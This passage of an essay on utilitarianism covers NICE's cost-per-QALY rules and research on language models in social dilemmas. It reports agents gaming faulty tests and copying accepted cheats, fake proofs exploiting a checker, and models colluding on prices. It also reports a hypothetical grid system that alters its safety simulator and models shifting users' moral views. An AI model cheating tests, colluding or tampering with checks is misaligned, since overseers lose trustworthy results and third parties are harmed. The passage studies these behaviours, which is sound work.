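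For its next list, in 1991, the commission sorted treatments into 17 broad categories and put care that prevents death and leads to full recovery near the top. Members then moved individual treatments by hand when their positions seemed unreasonable. Cost played a much smaller part. In 1992 the federal government rejected the plan because it thought the quality-of-life scores discriminated against disabled people. Ranking by the sum alone had failed, but Oregon revised the plan again, started using it in 1994 and kept a ranked list for decades.

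### NICE and the price of a healthy year

England has used QALYs for much longer. Since 1999, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has advised the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to fund. It compares a new medicine with current care and divides the extra cost by the extra QALYs. Its usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY from the early 2000s until 1 April 2026, when the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000.

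DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains how the old range worked. NICE would normally recommend a medicine below the lower figure. Between the two figures, its committees also considered factors such as the uncertainty of the evidence and how innovative the medicine was. A medicine above the higher figure did not count as cost-effective. But *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs* reports that committees have some discretion, even beyond the range.

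Several rules change the result for moral reasons. Since 2022, NICE has multiplied the QALYs from treating severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7, depending on how much health patients would otherwise lose. Suppose a medicine costs an additional £20,000 and produces half a QALY, which makes it too expensive at £40,000 per QALY. If the condition is severe enough for the higher weight, the gain counts as 0.85 QALYs and the cost falls to about £23,500 per QALY, below the new range. NICE also allows higher prices where a disease involves serious health inequalities. For very rare diseases, it uses a separate limit of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, which did not change in 2026.

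NICE still refuses treatments that work. In September 2026, its draft guidance turned down lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV better than daily pills do (Bone, 2026, *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use*). NICE accepted that the injection was more effective but did not accept that it was worth the price.

### What made NICE's method last

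NICE mostly judges one new treatment at a time, within a health service whose budget the government sets, and it doesn't decide how much to spend on schools or roads. Oregon, by contrast, ranked everything that a group of poor patients could receive in one list, so every odd result threatened somebody's existing care.

NICE's procedures also give losers a way to object without withdrawing their cooperation. NICE publishes draft guidance and invites comments before its independent committees decide. Companies, patient groups and professional bodies can then appeal on the grounds that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or reached a conclusion that the evidence could not reasonably support. The system also limits how often people can reopen a decision. NICE is not reviewing medicines it refused under the old threshold, although a company can ask for a new appraisal if it has important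 new evidence. In Binmore's terms, the system has an enforcer and allows controlled renegotiation.

Rules that override the welfare calculation have prevented some of the results that would have offended people most. Elected ministers also remain responsible for the most important decisions. NICE, for example, could not raise its cost-effectiveness threshold until the health secretary directed it to.

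This political control has also exposed drug funding decisions to outside pressure. In 2011 ministers set up a special fund for cancer drugs that NICE had turned down, and in 2016 they gave NICE a say over which drugs the fund would cover. The 2026 rise was part of a trade deal with the United States, according to *Benchmarking the UK's cost-effectiveness threshold* (ABPI, 2026), from the British drug industry's trade association. Companies respond to the threshold as Lucas would expect, since a firm that knows the highest price NICE will accept has reason to charge close to it. They also contest the measure. Writing for the association in August, Lamb warned in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026) that a new method of scoring health could restrict access to some medicines.

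A method that lasts does not necessarily maximise welfare either. NICE tells its committees to remember that money spent on one treatment is not available for others. Economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the NHS could gain a QALY for about £13,000 by spending more on its existing services. If that is still roughly right, each QALY gained from a new medicine at £35,000 per QALY displaces about 2.7 QALYs elsewhere. Marshall (2026) reports in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* that NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year under the new threshold, and that the trade association estimates 15,000 patients a year could benefit. Nobody can identify the patients who will wait longer for an operation or a nurse because of this spending.

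NICE may have survived partly for the uncomfortable reason that when it approves an expensive drug, the patients who gain are easy to identify, while those who lose don't know it and so can't appeal. Oregon's list, by contrast, made it easy to imagine a woman dying so that other people could have their teeth capped.

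## Language models in social dilemmas and as moral advisers

NICE's committees can adjust a calculation that gives an absurd result, and patient groups can appeal against it. Language models now make some decisions as people's agents, and people also ask them for moral advice. In the experiments covered here, most of the models calculated their own payoffs rather than everyone's welfare. Models still seem to offer a cleaner test of calculation than people do, because researchers can make a model write out its reasoning and can repeat the same decision hundreds of times.

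A model can refuse to cooperate without being utilitarian. It can also give utilitarian verdicts that don't affect how it acts. Its advice may change people whether or not the model follows it.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Experiments have given little support to the idea that people share by instinct and become selfish when they think. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested this idea on models. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a single round of the public goods game, again with four players and a pot that doubled. The model started with 100 points and had to contribute all or none of them.

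GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Making it write out five or six steps of reasoning first reduced its cooperation by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed a third of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 57.7%.

They also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out steps before answering. The table shows how often each contributed in the same game.

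| Ordinary model and reasoning counterpart | Ordinary | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | 96% | 20% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash, without and with "Thinking"** | 100% | 2% |
| **DeepSeek-V3 and R1** | 23% | 0% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking** | 99% | 93% |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but the gap was tiny for Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly kept its points even without explicit reasoning. How a developer trains a model seems to matter at least as much as whether it reasons.

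In a repeated version of the game, playing with o1 also made GPT-4o less cooperative. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o initially contributed 95% of the time and o1 20%, and after ten rounds the group's cooperation had settled below 50%. Within these groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. But all-o1 groups earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups.

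In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a longer game of 15 rounds. In each round, the copies could join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 of its 20 tokens and gave five or fewer in 69% of its decisions. The four ordinary models averaged between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens and never gave five or fewer. People in the experiment on which the researchers based the game averaged 18.3.

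Another reasoning model, o3-mini, fits the pattern less well. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6 as the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high. But it gave five tokens or fewer in 30% of its decisions at the highest setting, up from 7% at the lowest. DeepSeek-V3 is also hard to classify. It cooperated in only 3 of Li and Shirado's 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but gave 72% of its tokens in this longer game.

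### Whose payoff were they calculating?

In Li and Shirado's game, a model that aimed to maximize the group's total points would contribute however long it reasoned, because each contribution turns 100 points into 200. Their prompt didn't specify a goal. In one trial, GPT-4o's list of steps began with clarifying the objective and ended with considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest, so the model supplied a selfish goal itself.

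The model may have treated the task as scoring as many points as possible, since the prompt described a game in which players earn points. If so, the extra steps changed its interpretation of the task, and we can't infer that they weakened a concern for others. Li and Shirado also cite studies in which models became more cooperative after prompts or training gave them social goals.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the ambiguity by telling each model to maximise its own points. In one-shot social dilemmas, the five more recent models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. The older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, though only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. A player with those instructions should defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so the result shows that recent models understand the game and follow instructions. It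 is little evidence of what they would do with a different goal. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that ordinary models now defect as readily as reasoning models because developers train both on written-out reasoning.

A study of evolving populations seems to suggest the opposite. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four recent models to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs in the table near the start. The prompts asked for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. Pairs of strategies played 1,000 rounds, and the more successful attitudes spread through simulated populations of 12 agents until only one attitude was left. When the three attitudes started equally common, the cooperative one won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

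Because the prompts assigned the attitudes, this shows that cooperative strategies do well when players meet repeatedly, not that the models prefer to cooperate. Two cooperative agents earned between 2.6 and 3 points each per round, while two aggressive ones earned between 1 and 2.4. But when two-thirds of the agents started out aggressive and one move in ten went wrong at random, the aggressive attitude won most often in all 12 combinations.

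Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the experimenters asked the models to do.

| Experiment | Aim in the prompt | Rounds | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado | None | 1 in the main tests | Reasoning lowers cooperation |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None | 15 | Some reasoning models free-ride |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Maximise own points | 1 | Recent models defect with or without reasoning |
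| Zúñiga Bolívar | Write an aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategy | 1,000 | Cooperative strategies usually win from an equal start |

Cooperation can break down even when many rounds remain. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four kinds of social dilemma for up to 500 rounds, and instructed them to aim for long-term reward. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined when the agents could see more of the past. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see the last two rounds, but in 21% when it could see the last 80. Liu and colleagues think that agents with a long record still see old defections, so they keep retaliating when they might otherwise have resumed cooperating.

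Cooperation often fell less when agents answered without writing out their reasoning. But the researchers also trained a small model on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all taken from the public goods game. After training, the model cooperated more in all four games when it could see 80 rounds, with increases of 15 to 79 percentage points. Nearly all the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Still, the experiment suggests that explicit reasoning does not always harm cooperation, and that its effect also depends on what the agent reasons about.

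How the choice is described also matters. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) presents the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game as business decisions with moral stakes. In one version, two partners have signed a contract to report their monthly earnings truthfully and share them, so defecting breaks a promise. The other versions concern pollution and customers' privacy.

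All nine models cooperated more in these moral settings than in neutral ones. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20% to an average of 68% in the moral settings, while the rate for Qwen-3, a reasoning model, rose only from 0% to 8%. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, reached 47%, higher than two of the six non-reasoning models. The models had no explicit goal here either, so a promise influenced many of them without any instruction to give it weight, but few kept it reliably.

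### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Tewolde and colleagues also tested ways to make cooperation worthwhile for players who care only about their own points. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

One remedy is an enforceable contract. If the players agree that a lone defector must give the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Maya's contract with Ruth worked the same way, by making repayment her best option when the time came.

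Another remedy is to let players delegate their decision to a mediator. The mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A player who delegates then never does worse than by defecting, and does better if the other player also delegates.

The models proposed their own contracts and mediators and voted on them. The table shows average payoffs under each arrangement, on a scale from 0% (the payoff if everyone defects) to 100% (the payoff if everyone cooperates). The right-hand column shows payoffs after models that earned more had gradually replaced those that earned less.

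| | All six models equally common | After the successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **No arrangement** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 59% | 99% |
| **New partners, with each partner's record** | 32% | Not tested |
| **New partners, with their past partners' records too** | 23% | Not tested |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

So selfish calculation does not have to destroy cooperation if somebody enforces agreements or the same players keep meeting. The weak results for reputation are more worrying for moral practices. Hume thought people keep promises partly because nobody would trust them again if they didn't, and Gibbard's utilitarians rely on a public record of kept agreements. In these experiments, though, models were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated with somebody else than with a partner who had no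 record, so an agent surrounded by such models has little reason to build a good reputation.

### A model trained on *homo moralis*

Since much depends on the goal, Lu and colleagues tried to change it. They first found that GPT-4o, before they trained it, was far more cooperative than people. When moving first in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people, and changing the payoffs hardly affected its choices. The small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the same game.

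Lu and colleagues then trained two versions of GPT-4o on solved games. They trained one to pursue only its own payoff and the other to choose like *homo moralis*, an agent who also gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as she does. They asked both about self-driving cars that must sacrifice somebody in a crash. Both approved of cars that save the most lives. The selfish version's answers showed less willingness to buy one when its own family might be in danger, while the moral version's answers stayed the same whoever was travelling.

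The researchers also had the models set prices for two competing firms. When they hinted at collusion in the prompt, untrained GPT-4o charged close to what a monopolist would, and the moral version charged the least, though still more than the competitive price. When they stressed competition, the selfish version charged the competitive price, the moral version much less, and untrained GPT-4o somewhat more.

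The most cooperative model in the laboratory games was thus also the most willing to cooperate with a rival at customers' expense. A price agreement, like loyalty among corrupt police officers, is a form of cooperation that harms other people.

The low prices are also surprising, because the *homo moralis* formula leads to high prices if it covers only the two firms. Each firm earns most when both charge the monopoly price, so each would want both to charge it. The training may have taught the model a broader concern that included customers. If so, people who train a model on a precise moral formula can't assume the model will follow it in new situations.

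### How cheating spreads among agents

The games had no rule against defecting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents would follow an explicit rule after seeing others break it. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty automated test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

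Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Among agents running on one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when they worked alone, 4% cheated when a shared record showed only honest work, and 94% cheated when the record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that the system had accepted a cheat.

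One explanation is that the agents took the cheat's acceptance as permission to copy it, much as people break rules more readily when they see others get away with it. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which supports this explanation. But the record also showed the agents how to pass a test that no correct answer could pass, and some may have cheated mainly because they now knew how. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats in the record cheated too.

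Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest work of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, and its work carried no label showing the others that it had been accepted. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds instead of 30%.

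In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after one of these warnings when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the earlier cheat, but 82% did when the record showed that it had. People who want to protect a norm may therefore achieve much more by objecting before a breach has visibly succeeded.

It is less clear how long the damage lasts. In one experiment, agents moved on to a second problem with a blank record. On that problem, 32% cheated if the record for the first problem had also been blank, and 70% cheated if it had shown an accepted cheat. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, and in the large networks none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

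Although these agents were trying to pass tests rather than maximise welfare, the results suggest that a utilitarian deciding whether to commit a visible breach should count the breaches it would prompt in others as well as its direct effects. With one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, a single accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 17% to 58%. If five such agents saw it, we should expect about two more cheats as a result. The experiments give no reason to expect the same harm from a secret breach, since others can't copy it if they don't know about it.

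Agents can also defend a norm. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures. After one agent found a flaw in the program that checked their proofs, fake solutions spread through a shared library to the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents inspected the fakes, warned their peers, refused to continue and filed complaints, though no human had prompted them to.

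### Are the models utilitarian?

A model that maximises its own points in a social dilemma is not a utilitarian, and a model that shares them may not be one either, since it may just be following a rule. Researchers have mostly studied models' moral judgments with dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several.

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked six models to rate the moral acceptability of such sacrifices from 1 to 7. Each model first answered alone, and then two or three copies of it discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. After discussion, all six models rated direct harm for the greater good as more acceptable, although GPT-4.1's ratings shifted clearly only in groups of three. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about five for Gemma 3 and by less than two for GPT-4.1. Ratings did not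 change significantly when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch.

Groups of people shift in the same direction as groups of models, but apparently for a different reason. A questionnaire can estimate separately how much someone's answers depend on consequences, on moral rules and on a general preference for doing nothing. In earlier research with this method, people in groups became more sensitive to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that some models instead became less sensitive to moral rules, while others gave more weight to impartiality.

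The difference matters for the worry about moral practices because a group that attends more closely to consequences might notice that breaking a promise damages trust. If a group merely cares less about rules, it has one less reason to keep the promise and no better estimate of the harm. Both groups' verdicts can be described as utilitarian, but only the first group reasons in a utilitarian way.

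Even a single model's verdicts can be unstable. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that a reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, and raised the possibility that smarter models would become more utilitarian. Himmelreich (2026) repeated their experiment with different wordings in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* The original prompt said "You know the Trolley Problem" and asked "Should I pull the lever?" It did not explain that the lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. The table shows how often each model endorsed sacrificing the one person when the prompt only named the dilemma and when it also described the case.

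| | Lever, named | Lever, described | Footbridge, named | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| **o3-mini (reasoning)** | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| **o3 (reasoning)** | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 14% of its answers to that prompt, but it refused or gave no clear verdict in 69%, so the low endorsement rate doesn't reflect a moral objection. Nine days earlier, the same version of the model had endorsed pulling the lever in 30% of its answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o mini was consistent because it kept answering "yes", even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

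Reasoning did make a difference in the footbridge case, at least when the prompt described the case. Himmelreich concluded that the models have a utilitarian default in the lever case, which they give on many wordings whether or not they reason. He also doubts that such answers measure utilitarianism at all. The same doubt applies to people, since someone may endorse a sacrifice without caring equally about everyone. Neither dilemma tests whether a model would keep an inconvenient promise, though Backmann and colleagues' contract comes closer.

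### What moral advice does to people

Jim Everett, whose team ran the American experiments on trust in people who approve of pushing the stranger, has since studied AI advisers. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read advice from a human expert or an AI system. Some of the advice approved of killing one person for the greater good, and some rejected it because killing is wrong.

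Participants trusted AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice. They were also less willing to take an AI's advice in future and more inclined to blame someone who followed it. Even when they agreed with an AI's verdict, they expected to agree with the AI less often in future than with a human adviser.

Participants' trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the advice than on whether it was utilitarian, as Bostyn and colleagues had found with human partners. When the death was a side effect of saving others, about 70% approved of the sacrifice, and participants trusted utilitarian advisers more. When the death was the means of saving others, only 42% approved, and participants trusted utilitarian advisers less. But after Myers and Everett allowed for agreement, participants trusted both kinds of utilitarian adviser slightly less in both sorts of case. This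 differs from Bostyn and colleagues' conclusion that deontologists have no general advantage.

Their later studies found that people expect AI to give utilitarian advice. An AI adviser may therefore face some distrust before it gives any advice, while a human adviser would face that distrust only after giving utilitarian advice.

People can distrust an adviser and still follow its advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a summary in *Psychology & Psychiatry Journal*, describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants again trusted human advisers more than AI, especially when the advice was utilitarian. Yet they moved their judgments towards the AI's advice, and did so more when it was deontological. If that pattern holds outside experiments, distrust will only partly protect people from an adviser's influence.

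*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this influence lasts. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue from moral rules and another to argue from total welfare. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone once more.

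In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act did more good than harm, so the two moral views disagreed about it. In the other ten, the act did not bring enough benefit, so both views rejected it. This allowed the researchers to estimate two separate inclinations. If a person rejects a share *r* of the acts that both views oppose and a share *s* of the acts that only the rule-based view opposes, the standard formulas are:

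utilitarian inclination = *r* − *s*

deontological inclination = *s* / (1 − utilitarian inclination)

Someone who rejects 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second has a utilitarian inclination of 0.4 and a deontological inclination of about 0.83. A person can score high on both because she may care about consequences and still strongly dislike doing harm.

People who talked to the rule-based version became more deontological and those who talked to the utilitarian version became more utilitarian, but neither group became less inclined toward the other view. Both changes were large at first and still clear two weeks later, though the deontological one had faded somewhat. But participants answered the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the arguments about those cases without changing how they approach new ones.

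In a second experiment, 274 Americans were also asked after the conversations to judge 11 proposed policies, including compulsory vaccination, legal euthanasia and tighter gun laws. The researchers linked the rule-based version to less willingness to vote for each policy, through the stronger deontological inclination it produced. They found no such link for the utilitarian version. They suggest that people who want the best consequences still disagree about what a policy will do, while people who worry about breaking moral rules tend to prefer leaving things as they are.

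Utilitarian conversation therefore didn't make people more averse to rules in general, which is mildly reassuring. But none of these studies measured whether people kept promises, told the truth or trusted one another afterwards.

Such effects could matter more when many people consult the same model. If Whiff and Poof both ask it what to do, and each knows that the other will get the same answer, it can tell both to push and they will get 10 instead of 6. But if it tells every borrower in Maya's position to spend the money on patients, lenders like Ruth will learn to expect that and stop lending. Unlike a friend whose advice to Maya affects one loan, a model that gives the same advice to a million borrowers is in effect choosing a rule. Its advice should therefore take into account Harsanyi's question of what would happen if everyone knew of the exception in advance.

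## Giving an AI system the goal of maximising welfare

A model that advises a million borrowers still leaves them to decide whether to repay. Suppose Maya instead puts an AI system in charge of her clinic, with the goal of maximising welfare. The system has no savings to protect and no relatives to favour, so it may be less prone to the self-serving errors that Hooker and Hare feared. But Maya has to put the goal into a form the system can use. She can write a formula, or train the system on people's choices and let it learn one. Either way, the system pursues a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of welfare.

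An AI system can also search far more options than a person can. Suppose one plan in a million exploits a flaw in the proxy for welfare, scoring 100 while doing great harm, and the best of the other plans scores 20. A manager who compares 1,000 plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding a plan that exploits the flaw. A system that compares ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a more general result in which further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors in the proxy become more common relative to real differences in quality.

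Copies of one system also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 clinic managers has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to default on a loan. If they decide independently, about 50 default, and lenders can absorb the losses. If copies of one system run all the clinics, the average number of defaults is still 50, but there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 default together, and lending to clinics might not recover from that.

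### A good that the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which several goods draw on the same limited resources. A person values all the goods, but the objective she gives an AI system includes only some of them.

Suppose, for simplicity, that Maya's clinic produces only two goods, treatment and reliability. Reliability is how far patients, staff and lenders can count on the clinic's promises. The clinic's resources allow any combination in which treatment² + reliability² is at most 100, and total welfare is the sum of the two goods. Treatments are easy to count, so Maya tells the AI system to maximise treatment.

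| | Treatment | Reliability | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the system takes over** | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| **Early changes** | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| **Further changes** | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| **Later still** | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| **The system's best result** | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The system raises welfare at first, to a peak of about 14.1 when the clinic has about 7.1 of each good. But it keeps breaking promises after that, because each broken promise frees some staff time for treatment.

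Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system's objective omits some goods and the system settles into a fixed state, every omitted good is at its minimum. If any were left, the system could trade some of it for more of a good in its objective. They also give conditions under which welfare eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, pushing the world far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted good must be able to fall far enough. In their example, a system ranks online content using an objective that covers two of the four goods that matter. Whichever two it covers, total welfare eventually drops below its starting level.

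A utilitarian can reply that trust is part of welfare, so a complete objective would have stopped the system at 7.1. That is right, but trust is especially easy to omit because it is hard to measure and the damage may appear only after the treatment figures have improved.

One remedy is to forbid the system from changing the goods its objective omits. If the clinic had idle staff and started with 2 units of treatment and 8 of reliability, a system that had to keep reliability at 8 could still raise treatment to 6. This requires someone to know which goods to protect. Another remedy is to revise the objective regularly so that it rewards whatever people currently need most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can keep improving welfare if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not stop them from changing its objective.

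### Learned objectives and very capable systems

An AI system that learns its objective from people's choices can also mistake means for ends. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables or may only want to stay healthy, and common training methods don't distinguish between the two. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which even slightly confusing means with ends is disastrous.

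For example, suppose a village waits 100 weeks on average for each chance to build a well. Fundraising then takes a week and lowers the village's welfare by 1 unit. The well opens the following week and raises welfare by 20. The village gains 19 units every 102 weeks, or about 0.19 a week.

People choose to raise funds whenever they get the chance, so a system that learns from their choices might score a week of fundraising as +1. It could then earn 1 every week by fundraising forever, compared with about 0.21 a week if it built the wells. The village would get no wells and lose 1 unit a week. This result depends on the good outcome being rare and the system being able to repeat the unpleasant step indefinitely.

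*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, reaches a more general conclusion about fixed objectives that score only outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, nearly any such objective leads to catastrophe if the system is capable enough, although a system acting at random would be harmless. In one example, a system runs an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. It reduces outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

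Describing one safe outcome isn't enough, because the system may be unable to bring it about. If it could achieve any particular safe outcome only one time in a million, the designer would have to describe roughly a million of them. This argument assumes that the system can't use the value of one outcome to infer the value of others. That is unrealistic, since a system that learns that one blackout is bad can infer that similar ones are too. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the designer would still need to provide too much information. They show how competence can turn a flawed objective into a disaster, but don't estimate how likely that is. They also prove that a system with limited capabilities can do better than no system, just as Maya's clinic does well if she stops the changes early.

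### Planners that learn tax policy

Some researchers have built AI planners that aim to maximise a welfare score, mostly for simulated economies. The best known is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues described in 2022. Its simulated workers earn income by collecting wood and stone and building houses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the workers learn to maximise their own utility after tax, while a planner learns a tax schedule that maximises social welfare.

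Because the planner and the workers learn together, the planner can account for how they respond to a tax, which partly meets Lucas's objection to policies based on old data. In a simple economy with a known best tax, the planner found it. In more complex economies, skilled workers learned to avoid tax by shifting their income over time.

The planner's advice depends on how its designers define welfare. They defined it as either a utilitarian sum that gives more weight to people on low incomes, or equality multiplied by productivity. Suppose one policy gives equality of 0.5 and productivity of 1,000, and another gives 0.7 and 800. Multiplying the two figures gives 500 for the first policy and 560 for the second, so the planner would choose the second, whereas a planner that counted only productivity would choose the first.

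Later planners have followed the same approach. *TaxAgent* (2025) used a language model to set taxes and got a better result in simulation than three other tax systems, including one based on a standard economic formula. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tested a planner that could not see workers' skills, and this planner also beat a rival method that pursued equality but greatly reduced productivity.

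These planners can learn only from responses the programmers included. If simulated workers can't bribe an inspector or stop respecting a tax they think unfair, the planner won't learn that its policy could weaken honesty. This is a serious gap because taxation depends on moral practices that the simulation leaves out.

### A planner that real people voted for

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer et al., 2022) tested a planner on people playing for money. Groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game in which the pot grew by 60% and the planner decided how to divide it. One player received 10 coins each round, and the other three each received 10 or fewer.

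The researchers first trained simulated players to imitate human ones, then trained the planner to win their votes rather than to maximise total welfare. New groups of people played under the planner's scheme and a rival scheme, and voted on which to use again.

| Rival scheme | Share voting for the AI planner's scheme |
|---|---|
| **Equal shares for everyone** | 66.2% |
| **Each player's return depends only on her own contribution** | 60.8% |
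| **Returns depend on the share of her coins a player contributes** | 54.5% |
| **A scheme from a planner trained on selfish simulated players** | 57.2% |

The AI planner favoured players who had started with less, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. It had learned something close to a norm of reciprocity, although nobody had given it the goal of protecting one.

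When players started with unequal amounts, the planner trained on selfish players paid mainly the three poorer ones, who could outvote the richest. The richest real players soon stopped contributing, which left even the poorer players worse off. Binmore worried that losers would withdraw their cooperation, and here they did so within a ten-round game. The planner trained on human behaviour largely avoided this problem.

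This is encouraging for a utilitarian. A planner that predicts people's responses well may preserve a practice because it helps the planner reach its goal. But the game had only a few rules to discover, and the researchers could collect new data whenever the planner got something wrong, whereas a government could not rerun a society after its planner had damaged people's trust.

### Roles and reasons

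Several researchers think it is a mistake to give AI systems any total to maximise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the common assumption that an AI system should satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible. Preferences change and conflict, and people can misreport their preferences to a system that adds them up. The paper proposes that each system should instead follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on.

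An AI bookkeeper at Maya's clinic would then pay Ruth on the day the loan was due, because that is a bookkeeper's job. It could tell Maya that patients needed the money, but it wouldn't divert the payment. Ruth could predict this without knowing anything about the patients. A utilitarian might accept the arrangement as a useful division of labour, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base the norms on agreement rather than the welfare they produce.

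*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that a well-behaved system can still do harm inside a badly designed institution. For example, a social media platform treats a person's wish for friendship as "daily active users", which investors then treat as quarterly revenue. The paper therefore calls for changing AI systems and institutions together.

It also recommends what it calls thick models of value, which record why people hold a value and how it relates to other values. While a list of preferences might show only that someone ranks honesty above convenience, a thick model could also show that she values honesty because it lets people trust one another. That would help a system apply the value to a new case. In principle, this answers the clinic problem, since a system that modelled the purpose of promises would be less likely to break them to provide extra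 treatments. But Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### Promoting honesty honestly

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* departs furthest from maximisation. It argues that rational people mostly act within practices, such as mathematics or friendship, rather than towards a final goal. A mathematician advances mathematics by doing good mathematics. Scientists who wanted only to spread as much truth as possible might use fraud, threats and bribery, and science would then stop being a reliable way to find the truth.

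The essay applies this to honesty and kindness with the formula "promote x x-ingly". An agent scores an act by adding two amounts, each with an upper limit:

score = honesty of the act + expected honesty of the agent's later acts

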